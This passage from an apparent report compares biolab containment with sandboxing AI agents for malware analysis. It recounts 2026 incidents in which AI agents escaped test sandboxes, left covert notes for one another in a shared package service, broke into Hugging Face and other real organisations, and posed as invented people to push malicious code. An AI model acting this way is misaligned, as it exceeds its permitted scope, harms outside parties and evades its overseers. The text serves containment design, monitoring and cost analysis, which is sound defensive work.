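Both anthrax cases support keeping material after it has passed its test. The CDC discovered its mistake because it still had the plates a week later, and Dugway could retest only the 33 lots it still had, which left 53 others in doubt. A sealed file is much cheaper to keep than a vial of anthrax, and a scan next month may detect a threat in it that current scanners miss.

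Keeping everything forever is also risky, because the logs may contain customers' data and working passwords. Aycock and Barker wiped the students' code but kept the camera images and signed agreements in a safe for "a reasonable period". A malware laboratory needs a more definite limit. It can set a review date for each case, keep the original and the main log for as long as a legal claim is possible, and delete bulky copies and personal data sooner.

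### Closing the example package

Suppose the company obtained the file that the example package requested, and in the second run its code collected the fake cloud passwords and tried to send them to a second address. It did not try to spread, so the case stayed in Tier 3.

The agent proposes a verdict of "malicious" and lists the package's name, version and hash, the hash of the second file, and the two addresses. A program confirms the hashes and finds both addresses in the traffic recording. An analyst checks that neither address belongs to a service that other people depend on, then reads the report. The analyst replaces the quoted comment about the security team's approval with a plain description, in case another company's agent reads the report.

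The company removes the library, changes every password that was on the build server, and searches its network logs for the two addresses. It reports the package to PyPI by name and version. PyPI already has the package, so the company doesn't need to send any malware.

Staff copy the test machine's disk and memory, seal the copies together with the original package and the second file, and record a review date. They then wipe the test machine, reinstall its firmware, and reset the gateway, the relay and the agent's machine. They also wipe the computer that downloaded the second file, even though it never opened the file. A month later, someone rescans the sealed files and the released report with updated tools.

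## What the records of escapes show

Malware laboratories publish no regular counts of escapes, but biology laboratories have patchy records of theirs. In the summer of 2026, three organisations that test AI agents published detailed accounts of agents that had attacked real systems or people.

### Infections and escapes since 2000

Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, count 309 infections among laboratory workers and students, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes. They define an escape as a pathogen getting past a barrier because of a procedural or engineering failure. In four of the 16 escapes, the pathogen stayed inside the facility.

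Most of the infections came from fairly ordinary bacteria. *Salmonella* Typhimurium, which causes food poisoning, caused 154 of the 309 infections. About 81% involved risk group 2 pathogens, and only three infections involved group 4. Far more people work with group 2 pathogens, many of them students, and they may take less care because they think the risk is low, so these counts don't show that group 2 work is more dangerous.

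Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69% of the infections to procedural errors, which supports the common view that people cause most laboratory accidents. But the figure depends heavily on one bacterium, because 150 of the 154 *Salmonella* Typhimurium infections are in that category. Without that bacterium, procedural errors account for about 64 of 155 infections (41%), which is still the largest category. The category also includes suspected errors, poor training and the wrong choice of safety cabinet, so some of the blame belongs to managers.

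The list gives a cause for 11 of the 16 escapes. Ten were procedural failures, including the two American shipments of anthrax that laboratories had wrongly believed was dead, and one was an engineering failure. Most escapes made nobody ill. The main exception was in 2019, when a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released bacteria that infected 10,528 people with brucellosis.

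### SARS, 2003 and 2004

The SARS epidemic ended in July 2003. Within a year, the virus had escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing.

The first case, in August 2003, was a doctoral student in Singapore who was studying West Nile virus. An inquiry found that SARS virus from the same laboratory had contaminated the student's samples. The student had therefore taken precautions against the wrong virus. Blacksell and colleagues list 84 people as exposed, but nobody else fell ill.

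In December, a researcher at a military institute in Taiwan found leaked waste inside a sealed chamber and cleaned it up without full protection. The researcher flew to a conference in Singapore before falling ill. None of the 74 people exposed caught the virus. The laboratory was BSL-4, according to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, while the ones in Singapore and Beijing were BSL-3.

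The Beijing escape did the most harm. Staff at the National Institute of Virology had worked outside high containment with virus that had not been properly inactivated. A student caught it and travelled home by train while ill. Her mother, who looked after her, died. A nurse who had treated the student in Beijing also fell ill. Doctors recognised the disease only in late April 2004, about four weeks after the student's first symptoms. Blacksell and colleagues list 747 people exposed and 11 cases.

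Sources disagree on the number of laboratory infections even in this famous outbreak. Blacksell and colleagues record two laboratory SARS infections in China, while *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* counts four from the Beijing laboratory alone.

In all three places, the virus left inside a person who didn't know they were carrying it, so the walls and air filters did not stop it. Malware can escape a laboratory in a similar way, in reports and extracted files that people take past the barriers because they believe them harmless.

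### Pirbright, 2007

In August 2007, cattle on a farm in Surrey, England, caught foot-and-mouth disease. The virus was a laboratory strain, and the farm was a few miles from Pirbright, where a government research institute and a vaccine company shared a site. The company had recently grown the strain in large volumes.

Waste water from both organisations ran through one drain to a final treatment plant. An earlier treatment had not killed all the virus, so the drain had to contain what survived, but its old pipes leaked. Investigators thought that heavy rain had brought contaminated water to the surface and that construction lorries had then carried mud past the farm. Eight farms had infected animals by the end of September.

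Blacksell and colleagues classify the cause as engineering, the only such case on their list. That label fits the pipe, but the institute and the company had known for years that the drain needed work and had not settled who would pay for it, which could easily be called a procedural error. Similarly, the Beijing accident could be called an engineering failure, because nothing in the building stopped staff from taking live virus to a less protected room. Giving each accident a single label leaves out much of what contributed to it.

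### What the counts can support

The US Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. In 2024 it received 273 reports of releases, and none led to illness, death or spread. It also received nine reports of losses and none of theft. Eight of the losses were record-keeping errors, and a laboratory found the missing material in the ninth case. These figures come from the program's 2024 report, the newest annual report on CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* as of July 2026.

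An official report for 2018, quoted in Judicial Watch's *Records reveal safety lapses violations at US labs*, defines "release" broadly, as either an exposure at work or a pathogen getting outside its primary barrier. There were 193 reports of releases that year. The higher number in 2024 could mean more accidents or more honest reporting, and the totals alone can't show which.

Calculating a risk from a count requires a denominator, such as the number of people doing the work. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives one for the United States. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories submitted 639 release reports, 11 of which involved infections, and in 2010 about 10,600 people had approved access to the pathogens. If the workforce was that size throughout, about one person in 6,800 was infected each year. The same estimate can't be made worldwide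 because nobody knows how many BSL-3 laboratories exist.

Infections are also undercounted. Blacksell and colleagues found three in Canada in almost 22 years of published reports. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine in about six years, mostly among educated and experienced staff. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, a newer review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, covers three more years than Blacksell's review and reports more than twice as many infections worldwide, 712. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents.

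The totals are therefore minimums. They can't show whether BSL-3 work is safer than BSL-2 work, or whether American laboratories, with 77% of the recorded infections, are less careful or just report more openly. They do show that pathogens have escaped even from the highest level of containment, and that harm is very uneven. The Lanzhou release alone infected about 34 times as many people as all the recorded laboratory infections combined, so a laboratory's long run of harmless releases is little guide to how bad its worst one could be.

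### OpenAI and Hugging Face

AI agents carried out the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its customers' models have. It published a technical report about the intrusion on 26 August.

Each agent worked in its own container without direct internet access. But agents needed ordinary software packages, so OpenAI ran an internal service that fetched them from the internet and passed them on. Many tests and training runs used this service, often with the same password. Agents came to use it both to contact each other and to reach the internet.

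| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another in the package service | Did not yet know |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | An internal team saw some of the notes and forbidden internet access around this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service and probed the internal network | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
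| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took the service offline, closed the known flaw, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8–9 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet by a new route | Did not notice |
| 10–13 July | Found exposed Hugging Face passwords and broke into its production systems | Did not notice |
| 19–21 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure | Investigated an alert, linked it to Hugging Face and told the public |

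The alert on 27 June was the best chance to prevent the intrusion. The responders worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network. But the leaders who handled the outage eight days later did not understand that the message board existed or why it mattered. They treated the outage as a security flaw to repair. Testing resumed two days after they shut the service down, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

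Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI took three more days to find evidence that its agents were responsible.

The agents were looking for answers to their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks on the July message board came from those 198. The trouble in May also began with tasks that agents could not complete, because they could not access the files they needed.

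Some agents declined to join in. One hesitated to attack a company outside its task, but did so after another agent wrote "GO" on the message board. It treated a message from an agent it didn't know as permission, which is the same mistake the comment in the example package is meant to cause.

Rebuilding the service in early July erased the old messages, but it couldn't undo the training of the model behind most of the intrusion. OpenAI had trained that model while the first message board was in use, and that model's agents soon built another. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator control.

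OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor after the event with this behaviour in mind, so it might detect a new kind of misbehaviour less reliably.

### Anthropic's open connection

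OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents, covering six runs. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left that access open.

In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and took data. In another, an internal research model couldn't reach its target, searched about 9,000 others and broke into one. It stopped when it identified the system as real. The third incident involved the malicious package that caught the security company's scanner.

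Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed the incidents. The review began on 23 July, found them by the next day, and led to a public account on 30 July. But the earliest of the three incidents was in April, and nobody would have found it without OpenAI's announcement or some other reason to look.

In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of runs that its first, AI-led search had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. A malware laboratory that uses an agent to search its logs should expect similar gaps, and should first check that the agent has access to every log.

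Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but after closer study it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. In reruns, Claude Mythos 5, which had published the package, kept attacking even when Anthropic made the signs of a real network clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection made the incidents possible, but a more careful agent would have stopped when it saw signs that the network was real.

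### The AI Security Institute's open door

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. No barrier broke, as AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. Another agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

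This went on from 25 July until 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour. Later that day, according to Pinsent Masons, the institute disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre.

AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for older models and did not revisit that judgement fast enough as the models improved. Some instructions were also faulty, which led agents to believe they could succeed only by going outside the task, but agents with correct instructions sometimes misbehaved too.

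Nine of the ten runs used Claude Mythos 5, so about one in five of its 43 attempts went wrong. In Anthropic's first review, about one run in 23,500 did. The two rates are not comparable, because Anthropic counted every run in which a model might have got online, while AISI's agents all had an open connection and a very hard task. Still, they suggest that an agent's record depends as much on where it works as on which model it uses.

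### What carries over to malware analysis

The rates above are probably much too high for an ordinary examination. All these agents were told to attack something, whereas an agent that examines the example package is told to describe it. Most of them also lacked the usual safeguards, and OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get.

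Malware analysis resembles the recorded escapes more in its circumstances than in its tasks. It often raises questions that may have no answer, such as what an encrypted block does when the only key is on the attacker's server. An agent under pressure to answer might look for the key on systems it has no right to enter. With vetted access, it may also run with reduced safeguards.

The gateway in the set-up for the example package closely resembles OpenAI's package service. If it fetched missing libraries itself instead of holding copies, it would connect the test machine to the outside, as OpenAI's service did. Separate examinations also shouldn't share a gateway, because one agent could leave notes there for another.

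### Comparing the causes

| Cause | Laboratories | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Broken barrier | Pirbright's pipes leaked | OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws in the package service |
| Wrong configuration | Lanzhou's disinfectant had expired, so the treatment ran without working | Anthropic and its partner left the internet connected |
| Shared service | Two organisations at Pirbright used one drain | Many of OpenAI's tests used one package service and password |
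| Human procedure | A researcher in Taiwan cleaned up a leak without full protection | AISI kept allowing internet access without reassessing it |
| Late escalation | Doctors in Beijing took about four weeks to recognise SARS | OpenAI let the test continue after the alert of 27 June |

In Anthropic's four incidents and AISI's one, agents used access that people had left open, which seems to support the claim that most failures are procedural. But Anthropic's four all involved one partner and the same kind of mistake, so they are hardly independent evidence.

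OpenAI's case fits the claim less well. The company had tested its sandbox, and the agents could get out without anyone breaking a rule because they found flaws that even the software's maker didn't know about. Better staff training would not have made the package service more secure. When OpenAI closed one route, the agents found another within days.

The escape was a technical failure, but people decided how long the agents had, and the procedural failure to stop the tests sooner turned the escape into an attack on another company. If OpenAI had stopped the tests in late May or on 27 June, and restarted them only after removing the shared service, the break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises those missed signs.

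The laboratory figures also reflect the fact that a virus doesn't search for flaws in its containment. A cracked pipe can go unnoticed for years until chance or a careless worker exposes it. A capable agent may search for such flaws, and thousands of copies may search at once. An operator would therefore be wrong to conclude from Blacksell's 69% that training matters more than barriers for containing agents.

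### Who has to report, and who inspects

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021) explains that American laboratories working with the listed pathogens must report thefts, losses and releases, and that two laws from 2002 require the government to send the numbers to Congress every year. In 2024 the program carried out 196 inspections and had 230 organisations registered. It can suspend or revoke a registration, but did neither that year. It aims to issue each final inspection report within 30 business days.

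This system has large gaps. It doesn't cover *Salmonella*, the most common cause of recorded infections. In 2018, 127 of the 193 release reports came from laboratories not registered with the program. Inspectors can also be too close to the laboratories they inspect, as at Pirbright, where the ministry that licensed the site was also a major customer of the institute.

Incident reporting is less settled for AI developers. California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act require the largest developers to report certain serious incidents, but those rules don't cover a company that only uses an agent to examine malware. In July 2026, outsiders learned the details when the organisations chose to publish them. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the pressure on OpenAI. The company at first promised a report without giving a date, and published it five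 weeks after its first announcement.

Outside reviews of AI companies take place by agreement with the companies. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models and published their findings. METR's contract with Anthropic gives it wide access for an initial eight weeks. Both reviews began after the damage was done, whereas inspectors visit laboratories whether or not anything has gone wrong.

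The biggest difference is what counts as an incident. Under the American laboratory rule, a pathogen that gets past its primary barrier counts as a release even if it harms nobody. By that standard, both the internet access on 26 May and the takeover on 26 June would have been reportable, but the public heard of them only after Hugging Face had been harmed.

A malware laboratory can adopt the stricter definition internally with little effort. It would keep one log of every attempt by an artifact or agent to cross the primary barrier without permission, whether or not the attempt succeeded, along with the total number of examinations. The laboratory could then calculate the rate of attempts per examination, whereas biologists lack the total they would need to calculate a comparable rate.

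### Checking a set-up before and during use

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it now asks partners who test its models without the usual cyber safeguards to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed. It also asks them to have the model itself examine the configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, with people watching, no internet access and ideally a second sandbox around the first.

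For malware analysis, the same check should cover every service that the agent or the test machine can reach, and everything those services can reach. The agents at OpenAI had no direct internet connection, so a check that only tried to open a web page from the test machine could have passed there.

If an agent fails to escape in *n* independent attempts, its true escape rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. After 100 failed attempts, the rate could still be about 3%. An operator would need about 70,000 failed attempts to rule out a rate as low as the one in Anthropic's first review. The calculation also assumes that the attempts resemble the real work, but an agent may try harder or differently when it gets stuck on a task.

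Anthropic also wants partners to confirm that each task has a solution. Nobody can promise that for unknown malware, so the agent needs an acceptable way to fail. The instructions for the example package could say that "could not decode the block" is a complete answer, and that the agent should then stop and ask. They should also phrase limits as orders, such as "Do not access the internet", which still apply if someone has misconfigured the network. In that case, the statement "you have no internet access" would be false and may lead the agent to treat real systems as part of an exercise.

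During the examination, a monitor should watch the agent's actions and network traffic as well as its reasoning. Anthropic found that one kind of monitor, which reads the reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably in tests. A simple rule is even less vulnerable to misleading reasoning. If the example package's test machine contacts anything except the relay and the gateway, the run should end, whatever explanation the agent gives.

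Someone also has to be able to stop the work without first persuading others that it should stop. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. For an overnight examination in Tier 3 or 4, an automatic stop is the better default, because pausing a malware analysis rarely does much harm.

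Operators should take at least as much care when restarting an agent after an alarm as when stopping it. They should find out what the agent was trying to do and how far it got, tell everyone who handled earlier alarms, and set the containment tier again. Fixing only the flaw the agent used is not enough if the service it went through still connects the contained environment to the outside.

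## What containment costs

Stricter containment takes money and time. It can also limit what people learn, when a researcher drops a project or an analyst never gets to a sample. Government auditors have tallied spending on high-containment laboratories in some detail. Lost knowledge is harder to measure, and the results of the best-known attempt, a 2010 study of anthrax and Ebola research, have several possible explanations.

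### Laboratories that could not open

The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Kansas cost $1.25 billion and is meant to be the first American laboratory that can keep cattle at BSL-4. The Department of Homeland Security reported in May 2022 that construction was complete. Four years later the building still operated only at BSL-1 and BSL-2, according to *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (2026), an inspection by the USDA Office of Inspector General.

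Much of the trouble was a lack of proof that the building's systems worked as intended. An outside review in 2023 found no major fault in the design or construction, but it listed five failures, 117 inconclusive results and 57 missing items in the testing of those systems, known as commissioning. Without a complete commissioning report, the laboratory can't register to handle the most dangerous pathogens. The Department of Agriculture took over the building anyway in February 2024, and then found physical faults as well.

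By April 2026, the department had committed $40.5 million to repairs and new commissioning. The auditors added $35.3 million in running costs for high-containment rooms that were not operating as intended, and $2.6 million for future testing. This brings the total to $78.4 million, about 6% of the construction price, and the department expects to spend more.

Small laboratories can stand idle too. Los Alamos National Laboratory built a facility with two BSL-3 laboratories in 2003, but a lawsuit and concern about earthquakes kept it closed for more than a decade. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management of the National Nuclear Security Administration's Biosafety Laboratories* (2014) puts the cost of opening it at about $1.5 million, including $437,000 for earthquake protection, $478,000 for an environmental study and $368,000 for operating costs such as maintenance and utilities.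 Only about 600 of the building's 3,200 square feet were research space, and the rest was used for ventilation, maintenance and other support.

The auditors doubted that anyone needed the facility. They contacted two of the three federal agencies that Los Alamos had named as likely customers, and neither had specific plans to use it. Los Alamos and its sister laboratory at Livermore could not work out how heavily they used their existing biosafety laboratories. Nationally, GAO found in 2013 that no federal body knew how many high-containment laboratories the country needed.

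Running costs also depend heavily on the building. Tradeline's *Benchmarking operational costs containment facilities* (2012), a trade publication article, reports that utilities, maintenance and other property costs can make up 70% of a containment facility's operating budget.

Britain's plan to replace its main public health laboratories with a new campus at Harlow, in Essex, shows how much delay can add to costs. The National Audit Office's *Costs multiply as uncertainty dogs UK health security campus* reports that the estimate rose from £530 million in 2015 to £3.2 billion in 2023, and that the campus will be finished in 2036 at the earliest, 15 years late. The first figure left out some taxes and any allowance for risk, so this comparison overstates the growth. The office's *Investigation into the UK Health Security Agency's health security campus programme* (2024) notes that officials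 revised the estimate to £888 million later in 2015. The 2023 estimate is about 3.6 times that figure.

High containment accounts for a minority of the campus's remaining cost. UKHSA (2024), the agency that will run the campus, told Parliament that the building with the top-level laboratories would cost £0.8 billion of the £2.8 billion still to be spent. The rest was for lower-level laboratories, offices, infrastructure and moving staff. A design change to let staff fumigate rooms remotely added about £50 million. Each year of delay would add £100 million to £150 million, mostly through inflation. The government confirmed in July 2025 that it would go ahead with the campus, according to Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament.

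A malware laboratory needs no airlocks or filtered exhaust, so these sums are a poor guide to what Tier 4 would cost. A few computers with no network connection, kept in a locked room, are cheap. But an operator can easily repeat the mistakes by buying isolated machines before measuring the demand for them, or by treating a sandbox as finished before anyone has tested it.

### Papers per million dollars

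Two American laws, passed in 2001 and 2002, restricted who could work with certain dangerous pathogens and required laboratories to register. In 2010, Dias and colleagues examined whether the laws had slowed research. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015), a review by a CDC scientist, describes how they counted published papers on anthrax and Ebola virus, leaving out those the rules would not affect, such as review articles. They then divided the counts by research funding, using two databases of federal grants. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the laws don't cover.

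| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella*, the unregulated bacterium, also became more expensive, so the laws can't explain the whole increase. If the cost of anthrax and Ebola research would have risen by the same proportion without the laws, the additional increase was by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

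Even those adjusted figures probably exaggerate the effect of the laws. The anthrax letters of 2001 brought in a lot of new money, and new programmes spend heavily on equipment and staff before they publish anything. Morse points out that Dias and colleagues did not consider what kind of research the money paid for. Testing a vaccine on monkeys at BSL-3 or BSL-4 costs far more per paper than studying bacteria in a dish, and a shift towards such testing would not show up in *Klebsiella* research. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants.

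The number of papers on the regulated pathogens rose after 2002 because funding grew faster than the cost per paper. New scientists entered the field, though many soon left. International collaboration declined on anthrax but not on Ebola. The headline of The Scientist's article on the study, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, is stronger than this evidence supports.

The study also measured the effects of security rules more than those of containment. Laboratories already handled Ebola virus at the highest biosafety level before 2002, and the laws added registration, background checks and paperwork. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is the burden of approvals and vetted access, rather than that of a better sandbox.

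In 2004 and 2005, about 40% of the researchers who answered one survey said they had paid for required security upgrades out of research funds, and over 20% said the rules affected their collaborations. Yet in a later survey, 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens. Researchers evidently objected much more to how the rules worked than to regulation itself.

For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) interviewed people who had to follow the rules. Some institutions had cut visiting-scientist programmes because checking each person cost too much, and others had given up regulated research. The researchers did not try to quantify these losses, and they interviewed too few people to know how common the losses were.

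A review committee has to examine every research proposal to find the few that need special rules, so its workload depends on the total number of proposals. Similarly, if ten of a malware laboratory's 10,000 artifacts belong in Tier 4, the operator has to grade all 10,000 to find them.

### Quality and queues in digital forensics

Police digital forensic units in England and Wales face a similar choice between care and speed. The Forensic Science Regulator wanted them to gain accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, by October 2017, and many missed the date. Units pay fees to the accrediting body, and their examiners spend time testing each method, writing procedures and taking proficiency tests. Software updates can force them to retest some methods.

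Those hours come from the same people who examine phones and computers. In 2022, the police inspectorate found more than 25,000 devices waiting for examination in England and Wales. Accreditation was at most part of the cause, because investigators were also seizing more devices, each holding more data. Even so, the delay is hard on victims waiting to get their phones back, however good the laboratory's procedures are.

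The argument for validating tools is that one untested method can spoil many cases. The program that reported 84 visits to a chloroform page in the Casey Anthony trial, when there had been only one, would have made the same mistake on any similar file. Testing it beforehand on a browser history with a known number of visits could have revealed the fault and protected every later case. Validation is most worthwhile for tools that a laboratory uses often. Fully validating a script that an agent wrote for one sample would be a poor use of time, and checking its output by another method is usually enough.

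### Machines are cheap and reviewers are not

A container starts in a fraction of a second because the host's kernel is already running. Amazon specifies that a lightweight virtual machine created with its Firecracker software can start running programs within 125 milliseconds, with less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead. A full Windows virtual machine needs several gigabytes of memory and may take a minute to start, although restoring a saved state is faster. A dedicated computer can take much longer to prepare because someone has to wipe it and reinstall its firmware between cases.

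Some barriers also slow the work after it starts. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin found in 2019 that simple system calls took about twice as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container, and opening some files took more than 200 times as long. gVisor's developers have since improved file access. The delay matters most for packages with thousands of small files and hardly at all for a job that mostly waits for a language model.

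Agents are slow enough to make most of this overhead unimportant. CHASE took a median of 4.5 minutes per Python package. A lightweight virtual machine adds a tenth of a second, which is negligible by comparison, and even a one-minute Windows start adds only about a fifth to the running time.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing as running them. The company limits this by checking everything with small detectors and sending only suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more computing.

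Human review is harder to scale. In spring 2026, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. Software flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and the company began to fall behind on fixing problems. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the checking process. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use.

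### The pauses of summer 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored restricted code execution, then decided case by case which work could restart. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

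Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most had restarted by the end of August, but some were still waiting for human review.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published what the pauses cost. OpenAI mentions "significant cost and delays to frontier research", but a two-week pause doesn't necessarily delay a finished model by two weeks, because staff can do other work in the meantime. Some of the spending also went to security the companies would have needed anyway. Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work before the July incidents.

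A malware laboratory can make pauses much less disruptive by keeping examinations separate, for example by giving each test machine its own gateway. The operator can then respond to an alarm about one gateway by stopping one case, whereas an alarm about a shared gateway would stop every case. OpenAI moved its safety research to the new, stricter environments first. A laboratory could likewise decide in advance which cases to restart first, such as those involving software already running on a customer's machines.

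### Ten thousand artifacts a day

An invented example shows how these costs combine. A security company receives 10,000 artifacts a day, and an analyst costs it $100 an hour. Each artifact counts once, in the highest tier it reaches, and its cost includes any earlier reading. The five-minute delay in Tier 1 is close to the time CHASE takes, but the other inputs are assumptions that a real operator would have to replace.

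| Tier | Artifacts a day | Computing, each | Human review, each | Total a day | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | $0.50 | None | $4,500 | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 800 | $2 | None | $1,600 | 20 minutes |
| 3 | 190 | $10 | 30 minutes ($50) | $11,400 | 4 hours |
| 4 | 10 | $200 | 8 hours ($800) | $10,000 | 2 days |
| All | 10,000 | | | $27,500 | |

The average artifact costs $2.75. Tiers 3 and 4 receive 2% of the artifacts but account for 78% of the spending. About four-fifths of the spending in those two tiers pays for analysts, who do 175 hours of review a day, the work of about 22 people on eight-hour shifts. Monitoring at OpenAI's rate would add at most $2,000 a day, even if all the computing cost came from running models.

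Dedicated hardware adds little to the total cost. Suppose a Tier 3 set of four machines costs $8,000 and lasts three years. If each examination takes two hours, including the wipe, the set can handle 12 a day, and the hardware costs about 60 cents per examination. The company would need 16 such sets to keep up.

### Sending every unknown sample to Tier 3

Suppose 3,000 of the daily artifacts are unknown, not counting the ten in Tier 4. In the table, the agent resolves 2,810 of them by reading and sends the other 190 to Tier 3. A cautious manager might send all 3,000 to Tier 3.

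The daily cost would rise from $27,500 to about $194,700, roughly seven times as much. The company would need 250 sets of machines, at a one-off cost of $2 million. The harder requirement would be 1,580 hours of review a day, the work of nearly 200 analysts. Within two weeks, the review in Tier 3 would cost more than the machines.

If the company kept its 22 analysts, the queue would grow by 2,810 artifacts a day. After nine days it would exceed the backlog inspectors found across the police forces of England and Wales. The four-hour delay in the table would become weeks, and a warning about a malicious package would arrive long after customers had installed it.

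The stricter rule could even increase the risk of an escape, because it moves artifacts from Tier 1, where nothing runs, to Tier 3, where they are run. The manager would start 2,810 more unknown programs every day, each with a small chance of getting out. GAO similarly argued that each new laboratory adds to the national risk of an accident, however safe it is individually. The White House science office disputed that the overall risk had risen. The stricter rule makes sense for the company only if the extra runs prevent more harm than they cause.

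A simple comparison can help with that decision. Moving an artifact up a tier is worthwhile if

*reduction in the chance of a harmful mistake × cost of the mistake > extra cost of the higher tier*

An artifact costs $59.50 more in Tier 3 than in Tier 1. If wrongly clearing a malicious file costs $50,000 on average, the move pays for itself when it lowers the chance of that mistake by at least one in 840. The example package easily meets that threshold, because it has an encrypted block that the agent can't read and is already on the company's build server. A plain text file that no scanner has seen before probably doesn't. The manager's rule, if applied to all 2,810 artifacts, would have to prevent more than three such mistakes every day to pay for itself.

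### When the grading is wrong

An artifact can be graded too high or too low, and only grading too high shows up clearly in the accounts. Suppose the company wrongly sends 2% of its Tier 1 artifacts, or 180 a day, to Tier 3. The work in Tier 3 would nearly double, the total cost would rise by 39% to about $38,200, and analysts would notice within hours.

If the company leaves 10% of the artifacts that need Tier 3 in Tier 1, or 19 a day, daily spending falls by about $1,100 and the laboratory looks slightly more efficient. But if one of those 19 is malicious, passes as safe and causes $50,000 in damage, the loss is 44 times the day's saving. If the customer pays for the damage, it never appears in the laboratory's budget.

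An error at the top of the scale can be worse. If one worm a year escapes because someone ran it in Tier 2, and it causes $10 million in damage, the average loss is about $27,400 a day, as much as the whole laboratory spends. The Lanzhou brucellosis release suggests that $10 million could be far too low.

The company can look for hidden errors by re-examining 50 random Tier 1 artifacts in Tier 3 each day, at a cost of about $3,000. If 1,500 such checks in a month found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.2%, or 18 artifacts a day. The checks would also miss any error that occurs in both tiers. Still, they would let the company use a measured rate in the comparison above instead of a guess.

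These totals exclude what containment prevents the agent from learning. A program may hide its behaviour when it has no real network, and defences against prompt injection make some agents less useful. The company could estimate this loss by recording how many Tier 3 reports end without a clear verdict, and why.

### Working around the rules

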